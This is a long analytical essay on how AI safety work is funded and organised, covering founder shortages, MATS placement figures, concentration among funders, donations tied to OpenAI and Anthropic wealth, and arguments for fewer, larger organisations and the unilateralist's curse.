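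Cotra was also "very uncertain about how to think about seeding new research organizations". Open Philanthropy had found that these grants often brought complications not seen with academic research or career changes, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced. It therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a PhD. Each of these grants also took more of Cotra's time because Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on them.

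A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that the fund would also prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations, even if its donations doubled. Hobbhahn had expected funders to support new groups that met their standards, but the standards were high and almost nobody had time to assess groups against them.

### Kidd's argument about founders

By late 2025 money was easier to find, and Kidd was more worried about a shortage of founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argued that researchers get more respect, better pay and easier access to influential offices than founders or field-builders (people who recruit and train others). Someone who might have started an organisation therefore becomes a researcher or leaves the field. Kidd also thought that concern about AI risk tends to attract cautious, theoretical people, who are less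 likely to enjoy raising money or launching products.

He also blamed funders, who he said had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, and founders had learned not to count on support for ambitious plans. An influential 2022 memo had argued against building a mass movement because it might lower the field's quality. The frontier labs then grew two- or threefold a year.

Kidd's best numbers come from MATS, where applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold. The number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold a year. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but at that rate it would become about six times larger. Applications are a poor measure of talent, since people apply to more programmes when places are harder to get, but the gap between growth in applications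 and growth in researchers is large.

The rest of the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Kidd described the post as "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and acknowledged his conflict of interest. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, agreed that MATS had more trouble hiring because the field undervalued its kind of work. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought founding an organisation was already prestigious, at least once it had some momentum. Shlegeris and Nanda could both be right if the prestige goes mainly to founders who also do research, as Kidd said many successful founders do.

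Much of what Kidd asked for has since happened. He wanted funders to publish calls specifically for new organisations, and Coefficient Giving did so with Project Tailwind in September 2026. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn, and reported that 10% of its alumni had already co-founded an AI safety start-up. Kidd said he had done little to encourage them beyond a short talk to each cohort and an offer to chat. This is good news about the supply of founders, but it makes low status look like a weaker deterrent than he suggested.

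One commenter worried about the kind of founder that higher status would attract. Unlike a normal start-up, which learns from its customers, a safety nonprofit learns mainly from funders, frontier labs and the opinions of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, so an ambitious founder may build whatever Coefficient Giving or the labs already like. The commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing and build a team because they can't do it alone. Kidd liked the comment and said MATS tried to counter such pressures by choosing some mentors with unusual views.

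### Too few ideas and too few mentors

Critics often object that the field lacks good research agendas, and people able to lead them, more than it lacks organisations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group doesn't need a great agenda at first. It can spend a year replicating or extending other people's work, or take on projects that established organisations want to outsource, and its members will gradually develop their own ideas. He also thought that many people he knew could already run an agenda for three to ten researchers, despite having no leadership experience. Kidd thought that existing agendas, such as AI control, could usefully employ many more people. If ideas were scarce, he would fund contests and programmes to find new ones.

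Nanda was more doubtful about inexperienced founders. He argued that they constantly have to judge what is worth doing, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organisations looked doomed, and he struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. A reader asked whether Apollo had such a co-founder. Another named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, and a third pointed out that the officer's experience seemed to be in other fields.

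Kidd's counterexample was Nanda himself, who had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and later became one of the field's most influential mentors. It's a good argument for letting inexperienced people supervise research. But MATS supplied the fellows and ran the programme, so Nanda's success is weaker evidence about whether he could have founded an organisation at that stage.

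Another commenter thought that founders were likely to copy one another. The commenter saw little point in starting a fifth evaluations company when a founder could work on a problem that everyone else had missed. Incubators, pitches and calls for proposals tend to steer people towards ideas that are already popular. Kidd replied that only three or four evaluations organisations were a decent size, and that they had to study everything from biological risks to AI's ability to manipulate people. He would be happy to see the number of organisations like METR and Apollo double.

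Kidd is probably right that evaluations need more people, but there is a real risk that new organisations will copy existing projects, and Hobbhahn's starter grants could increase it. A team with six months of funding has to show results quickly, which favours familiar projects.

New organisations also need experienced supervisors. A commenter on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead* argued that a new technical organisation would compete with the others for potential research managers. Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce, but said that people become mentors by mentoring and that some newcomers had already managed teams outside AI safety. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, so many more people are now willing to supervise, at least for a few months. New organisations mostly use existing managers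 in their first year, but over several years they may well train more than they use.

### Talent concentrated in a few people

Hobbhahn argued that hiring hundreds more researchers would help even if a few exceptional ones do most of the useful work. His reasons were that a few hundred people were too few for such a large problem, that nobody can reliably identify the exceptional researchers in advance, and that even they achieve more with a team around them.

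He also pointed out that the argument doesn't tell us how large the field should be. People who make it usually have in mind a power law, a distribution in which a few values are enormous and most are small. If X is a researcher's contribution, x is any threshold within the range of the power law, and k is a number greater than 1, then

P(X > kx | X > x) = k^(−α)

where α describes how quickly large contributions become rare. The threshold x doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Contributions are therefore just as unequal among the top 500 people as among the top 10,000, and the inequality alone is no reason to stop at 500.

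That is correct, but the value of growth also depends on how well employers choose. Suppose the best researcher contributes 1 unit, the second best 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If employers have already found the best 500, the next 500 add only about 10% to the total. If they chose the first 500 at random from a much larger pool, choosing another 500 at random would double the total on average. Actual hiring is somewhere in between. Hobbhahn's strongest reply is therefore that exceptional people are hard to identify. This is truer of people with unusual research ideas than of programmers, whose skills employers can test.

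### Dilution

Kidd said he didn't really understand the fear that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. He argued that programmes like MATS could keep high standards, forums could moderate weak posts, and funders could slow growth as a last resort. Since most smart people don't work on AI safety, he thought newcomers might even raise the field's average quality.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that filters become less reliable when more people try to get past them. Rejected applicants learn what selectors look for, and some press the field to lower its standards. Another commenter argued that newcomers need time to absorb what the field already knows, and that if the field grows too fast, they learn mostly from one another.

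They argued particularly about MATS, which accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd said that the standard had risen with every programme, and cited mentors' ratings, job placements and coding tests. Habryka thought it obvious that the typical fellow had got worse, and said half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, but Kidd disagreed.

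The falling acceptance rate doesn't show whether the quality of fellows has changed, because an increase in applicants gaming the process would lower it too. One person who took part in both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had fallen slightly. He found more people impressive in the early cohort, but also more people very incompetent. He thought most recent fellows were seriously concerned about existential risk, though a few seemed to have barely considered it.

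Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different abilities. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine-learning experiments, and considered this an improvement. Habryka cared more about whether fellows had their own understanding of what the field should do. A new organisation can hire engineers by Kidd's standard, but its founders must also meet Habryka's, because no one above them will correct a bad choice of direction. Habryka wanted many more people to start organisations, provided they had first shown good strategic judgement.

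### Organisations that make AI more dangerous

Hobbhahn accepted that a safety organisation might switch to building more powerful AI, a risk that critics of the OpenAI grant also raise. He thought funders could limit this risk by choosing leaders who had cared about safety for a long time and projects that had little to do with capabilities. He also argued that an organisation with less than about $50 million couldn't train a model close to the frontier.

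Coefficient Giving's latest grants to Redwood and Resolution are each larger than that. Frontier training has become far more expensive since 2023, so neither could easily become another OpenAI. But an organisation can speed up AI progress without training its own frontier model. Habryka expected many young founders to end up selling the labs reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which models practise. A founder might claim, for example, that teaching a model to navigate Wikipedia reduces hallucinations, when Habryka thought it would mainly make the model more capable.

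Kidd knew of only two start-ups of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Another commenter thought some environments would do more good than harm. For instance, if training made models lie less in ordinary work, a lie with a sinister purpose would be easier to notice.

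Kidd's count is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how much harm each organisation could do. One commenter contrasted safety funders with venture investors, who can't lose more than they invest and so can make money by backing many very risky companies. The harm a safety organisation can do has no such limit, so backing many risk-loving founders isn't a sound strategy. Kidd answered that most start-ups could add little to the enormous effort already going into AI capabilities, with exceptions such as a new frontier lab or a toxic advocacy group. That seems true of most small research groups. Funders still need to watch for the exceptions, because one could do more harm than many successful grants do good.

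### Whether founders should be managers instead

A reader suggested to Hobbhahn that most people who could found an organisation could also be middle or senior managers in an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Hobbhahn replied that it depended on how soon they would get a team, whether the employer would support their research agenda, and how large the field needed to become. Existing organisations were hiring slowly in 2023, so he thought a founder could build a team faster.

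The reader wasn't convinced, because large companies generally grow by about the same percentage as small ones and so add more people. Growth of 10% adds five jobs at an organisation of 50, and less than one at an organisation of nine, about the average size on McAleese's technical list. Another reader used to think that expanding existing organisations was better, but changed his mind after talking to people who worked at some of them and learning how hard it was. Someone else noted that many people live where there is no AI safety organisation and can't or don't want to move.

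Hobbhahn told critics who worried about a shortage of research agendas that a new group could begin by copying or extending existing work. This doesn't fit very well with his other replies, because the best reason to start a new organisation rather than join an existing one is that no existing one would support the founder's own agenda. Someone who plans to extend Redwood's research, for example, should probably apply to work at Redwood first.

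### What has changed since 2023

Money is much less scarce, mainly because Coefficient Giving has expanded so quickly. Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years.

Existing organisations can therefore grow faster than Hobbhahn expected. Epoch AI, for example, is roughly tripling its capacity. This growth also means that a new organisation does more harm if it fails, because its staff are more likely to have had another offer of safety work.

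Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which is almost the reverse of Hobbhahn's complaint. Many applicants would disagree. One of them replied to Muehlhauser that organisations keep announcing a shortage of people, encourage everyone to apply, and then reject nearly all of them. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, according to an analysis of its selection process. Most likely, the field lacks founders and experienced managers but still turns away many promising juniors. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) still thought that a lack of organisations was at least partly holding back AI safety, as they wrote in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*.

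Funders have only partly adopted the starter package. BlueDot began making fast grants to new projects in 2026, but the grants average about $7,200. Hobbhahn's six-month package would be 35 to 70 times as large, so a group that wants to hire a team still has to persuade a bigger funder.

Money could also become scarce again. Chen asked several people how likely frontier labs' valuations or revenues were to fall by perhaps 80% within two years. One passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. New organisations with short grants and few donors would be especially vulnerable.

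Hobbhahn also set a benchmark, which was that at least half of MATS fellows should get jobs immediately after the programme. He said in 2023 that the field wasn't even close. Nobody seems to have published exactly this figure since, but several surveys come near it:

- *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) found that 49% of the alumni surveyed had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing independent research. Some had finished the programme long before.
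- *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed for an extension. Within five months of leaving, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but 33% were doing independent research, and the two groups may overlap.
- MATS reported in 2026 that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security.

Most fellows who want to stay in the field therefore seem to manage it eventually. But few can start a job straight after the 10-week programme, because over 80% now receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and money for computing. By Hobbhahn's literal standard, the field is probably still short of half. Fellows do research during the extension and may learn more from it than from a first job, but they still have to find an employer afterwards.

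The number of fellows is also growing. MATS now runs three programmes a year. If each has 120 fellows, employers would need to hire 180 of them a year to meet the benchmark, which is about a sixth of the number of people McAleese counted in the field in 2025.

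## The case for more funders

A seed grant adds an employer to the field without adding a funder. If one donor pays for ten research groups, the groups may disagree about alignment, but none can easily do work the donor refuses to support. All ten are in trouble if the donor loses money or interest. Some people who want a more varied field would therefore rather look for donors than for founders.

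A new funder adds most when it brings its own judgement as well as its own money. Some of Dustin Moskovitz's money now goes through Lightcone Commons, whose evaluators may favour different groups than Coefficient Giving does. Conversely, twenty donors who follow the same adviser may choose much as one donor would.

### Coefficient Giving's argument

Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, has argued for more competition. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) was partly an appeal to wealthy people to take Coefficient Giving's advice, but it also described fairly candidly what the organisation couldn't do.

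Good Ventures doesn't accept every recommendation that Coefficient Giving makes. Coefficient Giving gave the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. In January 2025, Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours had already published a longer list of what Good Ventures had stopped funding: many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list also included many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence. By law, a private foundation also can't pay for election campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying.

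Another funder can fill some of these gaps, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did when it recommended a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025.

Policy groups have a further reason to want several donors. A legislator may ignore a think tank because of who funds it. Coefficient Giving thinks that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. It has therefore usually advised other donors on their own giving instead of pooling everyone's money.

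Attacks on policy groups' funding are now common enough to make this a practical concern. For example, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner in September 2026, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic backed organisations warning about AI's harms. Such an article can damage the groups without finding a mistake in their work. A group with many unrelated donors would be harder to dismiss in this way.

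Coefficient Giving also argued that the whole field was short of money. It estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. But Manifund expected AI safety funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026. If climate giving has stayed the same, it would be only about five to eight times that amount. The two estimates of AI safety giving may not cover quite the same work, but a general shortage of money is clearly a weaker reason to recruit donors than it was in 2025.

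Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the ones Good Ventures would make with a little more money. This is plausible if Good Ventures has already funded the best projects it is willing to support, while equally good projects outside its scope have no funder. But Coefficient Giving published no calculation, and it was trying to attract donors at the time.

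The multiple also applies to grants that Coefficient Giving's staff selected, so a donor who chose grants alone couldn't count on it. It should fall as new donors fund the best neglected projects. Some of it may also come from a kind of matching that is worth less than it seems.

### How a limit on one donor's share creates a match

Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source. Under such a limit, the amount a grantee can accept from its largest donor depends on how much others give.

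Suppose a research group won't let any donor supply more than half of its budget. It has $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from other donors, and it could make good use of $6 million. Good Ventures would give more, but the group has to refuse. If a new donor then gives $1 million, the group can accept another $1 million from Good Ventures, which in effect matches the new donor's gift and brings the budget to $6 million.

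More generally, let c be the largest fraction of the budget that one donor may supply, and let O be the total from everyone else. The most that the largest donor can give is

D = cO / (1 − c)

If the largest donor's share of funding is capped at c, each extra outside dollar allows that donor to give another c/(1 − c) dollars. That is 50 cents if the cap is one third, $1 if it is half, and $4 if it is 80%.

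The formula also explains why organisations find it hard to depend less on one funder. In early 2025, many safety organisations reportedly got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. One with $4 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from other donors would have to quadruple those other donations to bring Good Ventures' share down to half without taking less of its money. A group at its limit that loses $1 million from another donor also has to give up $1 million from Good Ventures.

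Donors could overestimate the value of this match, because Good Ventures would probably have given its extra $1 million to another organisation. If that organisation would have done 80% as much good with the money, the outside donor's $1 million achieves as much as $1.2 million, not $2 million. The match is worth its full value only if Good Ventures would otherwise have wasted the money or left it unspent. Some of it might have gone unspent for another year, because there were too few grantmakers to spend everything.

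A group can also meet a limit on any one donor's share of its budget while still depending on one adviser's judgment. In 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety and security, and it offered to build a portfolio for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. If its staff recommend the same group to Good Ventures and to an outside donor, neither needs to supply more than half of the budget, but the same people have chosen all of it. The group is still safer than it was with a single donor, because one could leave without the other.

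### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

The best evidence that a second funder's judgment helps is a mistake that Coefficient Giving admitted. It was slow to increase its grants for technical safety research after coming to believe that progress in AI was making that research more valuable, and it was still catching up in October 2025. It said it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of this work.

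JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the fund in 2023. It pools money from several donors and tries to move quickly on urgent projects. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. One of its grantmakers said the grants did about as much good per dollar in both years. If so, Coefficient Giving could have spent tens of millions of dollars more in 2024 without lowering its standards.

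Zhang's fund raised only about $30 million in its first three years, which was much too little to make up the difference. It could keep some teams going until a larger funder was ready. That may be the most a small fund can do for the field as a whole, but it matters a great deal to a team about to run out of money.

Coefficient Giving was slow partly because of an error of judgement and partly because it had struggled to hire senior staff. A donor who waited for its advice would have faced the same delay, but Zhang could assess projects himself.

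### Money from OpenAI

The wealth of the biggest potential new donors comes from the companies that safety researchers study. At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140 billion of this was equity in OpenAI, and nearly all the rest was rights to more OpenAI shares. The foundation had started that year with $14 million on hand.

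The OpenAI Foundation's grants are growing fast from a low base. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. In eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion of commitments and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). That $1 billion is only about 0.6% of the foundation's assets.

Much of this money has little to do with AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research, and its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. Safety researchers are most likely to get money from the "AI resilience" programme, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs.

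The foundation's conflict of interest is large. On the end-of-2025 figures, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation almost $17 billion, many times the total it has given away. A grantee could contribute to such a fall by finding a serious flaw in OpenAI's models or persuading a government to delay their release. The foundation's mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone, so its board might well accept the loss. But a researcher whose next grant depends on the foundation would have an obvious reason to study something else.

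The foundation also controls OpenAI, so its directors could do more for safety by telling the company to change a model or delay its release than by paying outsiders to recommend those steps.

### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing could produce three streams of donations: from the company, its employees and its founders.

Anthropic put the 5% of its shares that it had pledged into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes as an LLC that the company wholly owns. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The company won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and it does most of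 its safety research in-house. So independent safety organisations may get little of this money, and Anthropic will decide which ones receive any.

Employees could matter more to the field. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at about $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and the company would add $53 billion. With the Public Benefit Fund, the total came to $156 billion.

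Four days later the shares had fallen to $87.64, and the same calculation gave $144 billion. Donors would need to spend only 0.7% of that on AI safety in one year to match the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The founders' pledges would add $112 billion at the initial offering price, but they are the least certain of the three. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on amounts, dates or recipients.

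Little of this money can arrive immediately. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the company's founders may have to wait a year to sell some of their shares. Donors can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity. Someone who starts an organisation in early 2027 expecting Anthropic money could easily run out of cash before it arrives.

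All three streams depend on Anthropic's share price, so they would leave the field more exposed to a crash in AI valuations. Stan described independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

The older money isn't entirely separate from Anthropic either. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and he and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to an Associated Press report on Anthropic's listing. But if that nonprofit pays for their grants, how much they give still depends on Anthropic's value.

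### Whether the new donors would choose alike

Some critics doubt that $1 billion a year from Anthropic's staff would make AI safety funding more varied, even if it came from thousands of separate donors. Many of these critics belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many of the field's donors and researchers.

Their argument holds even if nobody gives orders. Anthropic tends to hire people who already think that building frontier models is a reasonable way to make AI safer. These employees then hear the same arguments, befriend the same people and own Anthropic shares. When they want to donate, they ask the same few advisers. Their gifts therefore go mainly to technical research and evaluations that Anthropic can use, and little reaches groups that want to slow or stop AI development. Each donor may be sincere, and most would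 say they were funding the best work.

The effect on concentration could be large. With the funders' expected grants for 2026, the index of concentration was equivalent to about three equal-sized funders. An extra $1 billion would change this number in very different ways depending on who chose the recipients:

| Who directs the extra $1 billion | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|
| 1,000 employees, each choosing independently | 7.2 |
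| One new adviser, whom they all follow | 3.8 |
| Coefficient Giving | 2.0 |

The result should lie between these cases. Alexander Berger thinks Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but doesn't expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", the Associated Press reported. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and some of them surely disagree with its policies. But busy people with no grantmaking experience usually want advice, and few places offer it.

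Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to existing organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs, in which it asked labs to use evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman mapped the forum's members and found that many shared staff, board members and donors with one another, with charities and with AI companies. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, run Longview's AI programme and helped found a research institute with similar funders.

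Bak-Coleman then applied a test from the conflict-of-interest policy of METR, one of the best-known evaluators. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. He suspects most people would if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid the inspectors.

This argument is strong on public trust but weaker on the quality of the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify an evaluation that came out differently because of money, and he says his point is about structure, not individual motives. In a field this small, nearly everyone with relevant experience has worked for a lab or somebody who shares its donors. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were more independent but probably less able to tell when a model was deceiving them.

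Some groups are also willing to offend possible donors. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that could improve itself and escape human control (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). But a well-known organisation can take that risk more easily than someone seeking a first grant, and nobody can count the criticisms that cautious founders chose not to publish.

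Labs also fund non-technical work. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation may well be useful, but we can infer little from it about how Anthropic or its staff would treat a group campaigning for rules Anthropic opposed.

One critic suggested a sensible five-year test of the argument. If the argument is right, wealth from Anthropic should come to supply more than 40% of the money for safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI should grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Slow growth could have other causes, such as weak leadership or an unpopular message.

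### Governments and older foundations

Governments and long-established foundations could balance the labs' funding, because most of them have no shares in AI companies to protect. So far they have funded little research outside the labs.

Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and supports outside ones through the Alignment Project. The project started in July 2025 with about £15 million, and Anthropic was among its backers. Government funding can therefore include money from AI labs, but the civil servants who choose the grants have less reason than Anthropic's shareholders to care about the company's value.

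Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academics and expects to double its AI safety grants in 2026. Its wider AI programme also pays for work that makes AI more capable. Its money comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Their fortune comes largely from the company that owns Google DeepMind.

Humanity AI, which is led by ten philanthropies, is further from the labs. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million to nonprofits in the United States for community-led projects in education, work, and arts and culture. A trade union that wants a say in how an employer uses AI could apply, but a group studying whether models deceive their developers would have little chance. This kind of funding makes AI governance more varied but does little for technical safety.

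Other old foundations, including Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton, have started to fund some work on AI safety or governance. These foundations could give far more than they do now, and their endowments don't depend on one AI company. Until they give more, a technical group that wants a new main donor in place of Good Ventures will mostly find donors whose wealth comes from AI.

### Objections to adding funders

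Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy and matches donors with scientific projects, warned in the Associated Press report that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Someone who got rich building AI models may understand the technology very well but be unable to tell whether a new founder can manage ten people.

New donors can hire people who know how to evaluate AI safety grants, but such people are scarce. Early in 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought that only 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously doing this work. A new foundation that recruits one of them takes that expertise away from another funder. If it relies on an existing adviser instead, it gives up much of the independence that made it valuable. Training new grantmakers avoids both problems, but it takes time, and beginners will make some bad grants while they learn.

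More funders also mean more work. Suppose a funder needs 40 hours to investigate a group, whatever the size of the grant. One funder can give the group $2 million after 40 hours, while four funders giving $500,000 each will need 160 hours between them. The founder has to answer four sets of questions and later write four reports. Donors can save time by sharing evaluators, as those who join Lightcone Commons do, but then they are also likely to share the evaluators' mistakes.

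The most worrying objection for new donors is that they will fund projects that better-informed funders have rejected. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are good, and that an experienced funder accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It funds 16 good projects and 16 bad ones, and only four of the 68 it rejects are good.

An equally skilled second funder then chooses from those 68. On average it will accept about three good projects and 13 bad ones, so only a fifth of its grants will be good, compared with half of the first funder's, because it started from a much poorer selection. If some of the bad projects are harmful, adding funders also makes it more likely that someone will fund one.

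This calculation assumes that the first funder rejected projects because it thought they were bad. Coefficient Giving's case for more donors is based on other reasons for rejection: Good Ventures considered the work outside its scope, an American donor would have damaged a European group, or no grantmaker had time to investigate. Projects rejected for those reasons may be as good as the ones that were funded. A new donor should therefore find out why earlier funders turned a project down, and founders should be ready to explain. Funders could help by telling applicants the real reason, though overworked grantmakers often don't have time.

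## The case for fewer and larger organisations

New founders and new donors would both make the AI safety field more fragmented. Some people would rather give most of the new money to existing organisations and merge some of the smallest ones.

The fullest case for this view comes from the head of a two-person research charity, who wrote about effective altruism as a whole after FTX's collapse. He thought it odd that a few funders with similar views supported so many tiny charities, which would have made more sense to him if the charities had many different donors. He argued that a funder paying for two competing groups is in much the same position as an organisation with two competing teams. But an organisation has managers who can move people between the teams or close one.

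AI safety fits his description well, because one funder supplies most of the grant money and the average technical organisation has only about nine full-time-equivalent staff.

### What small organisations cost

Staff can't easily move between small charities to do urgent work. The critic contrasted this with Amazon, which built the first version of Prime in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly put the right people on it. Nobody has that authority over a group of independent charities. Their leaders are especially hard to move, since funders often know and trust them personally. The critic had seen grant rounds that needed trusted people for a few weeks, but those people worked for other charities with their own missions and funding agreements.

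An employee who wants to try a different team usually has to resign and apply for a new job, which can take two to six months or longer. The critic learned most as a programmer when he joined a sizeable engineering team, and later found working in a tiny one isolating. Separate organisations sometimes lend each other staff, as when Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but they have to negotiate each loan.

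He also thought that boards were a poor substitute for managers. A manager works full time, has a boss and usually gets some training. Board members mostly volunteer in their spare time, and nobody supervises them. The staff often choose the board that is supposed to oversee them. Having 20 small charities instead of one large one means finding 20 good boards instead of one.

Every charity also needs accounts, contracts, payroll, computer security and a fair way to handle complaints. The critic spent months choosing accountants and setting up payments before a larger charity took over much of this work. Founders rarely enjoy these tasks or do them well, and a mistake can harm employees who have nowhere else to complain.

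Weak support may put off experienced people in particular. One community organiser found that students were happy to try a project with no clear structure, but people ten years into a career wanted reliable pay and colleagues. Others mentioned parental leave and health insurance. AI safety is short of experienced managers, and offering them mostly insecure jobs could make the shortage worse.

The critic's last complaint was that failing charities decline slowly. A large organisation can end a project quickly and give its best staff other work. To do the same, a charity with a single mission has to dismiss everyone, so its leaders find reasons to continue. They apply to a funder, wait two to six months, are politely told to try elsewhere, and then apply to one or two more. Three attempts would take six to 18 months. Meanwhile staff leave, and a small grant may keep an almost empty organisation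 alive. Having more funders could prolong the decline, because a struggling founder would have more of them to try.

He still thought a new charity made sense if its parent would face serious legal or reputational risks, if important donors disliked the parent, or if its job was to judge senior people or other organisations. The last exception covers much of AI safety, including the groups that evaluate frontier labs' models. His argument applies better to groups that do research or train newcomers.

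### Apple and Y Combinator

People often defend small organisations by pointing to what start-ups achieve. The critic replied that Apple's value had grown from about $30 billion in 2005 to $2.7 trillion when he wrote. That gain was more than four times the combined value of all the companies that had gone through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which was about $600 billion.

His comparison is flawed because he chose Apple after it had succeeded. An investor in 2005 would have had to pick it from hundreds of large companies, including General Electric, which was then worth far more and later lost most of its value. The Y Combinator total includes every company the incubator backed, including the failures. A fair test would compare all the large companies of 2005 with all the start-ups, and would also account for how much investors put into each group.

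A grantmaker can therefore learn very little from the comparison about which small group to back, or whether to back one at all. Charities also have no share price to show afterwards which ones succeeded. The numbers are some evidence that a single exceptional organisation can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. But Apple was once a small start-up, so that evidence supports trying many small groups and expanding the best as much as it supports favouring large ones.

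### The unilateralist's curse

Having fewer independent decision-makers might also prevent some harmful mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Even if nine out of ten people correctly hold back from a harmful step, the tenth may still take it, so the person who most overestimates its benefits decides for the whole group.

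One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits would do little harm, imported a dozen or two from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that N people judge a harmful step independently, and that each has a probability p of thinking it is a good one. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

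P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten people each independently have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%. For three people it is 27%, and for 20 it is 88%. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased in favour of acting.

A group can lower this risk by requiring more of its members to agree, but then it may block good projects. The table below shows the same calculation for ten people who judge independently and are each wrong 10% of the time, whether the project is harmful or good.

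| How many must approve | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | almost 0 |
| Any two | 26% | almost 0 |
| A majority (six) | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | almost 0 | 65% |

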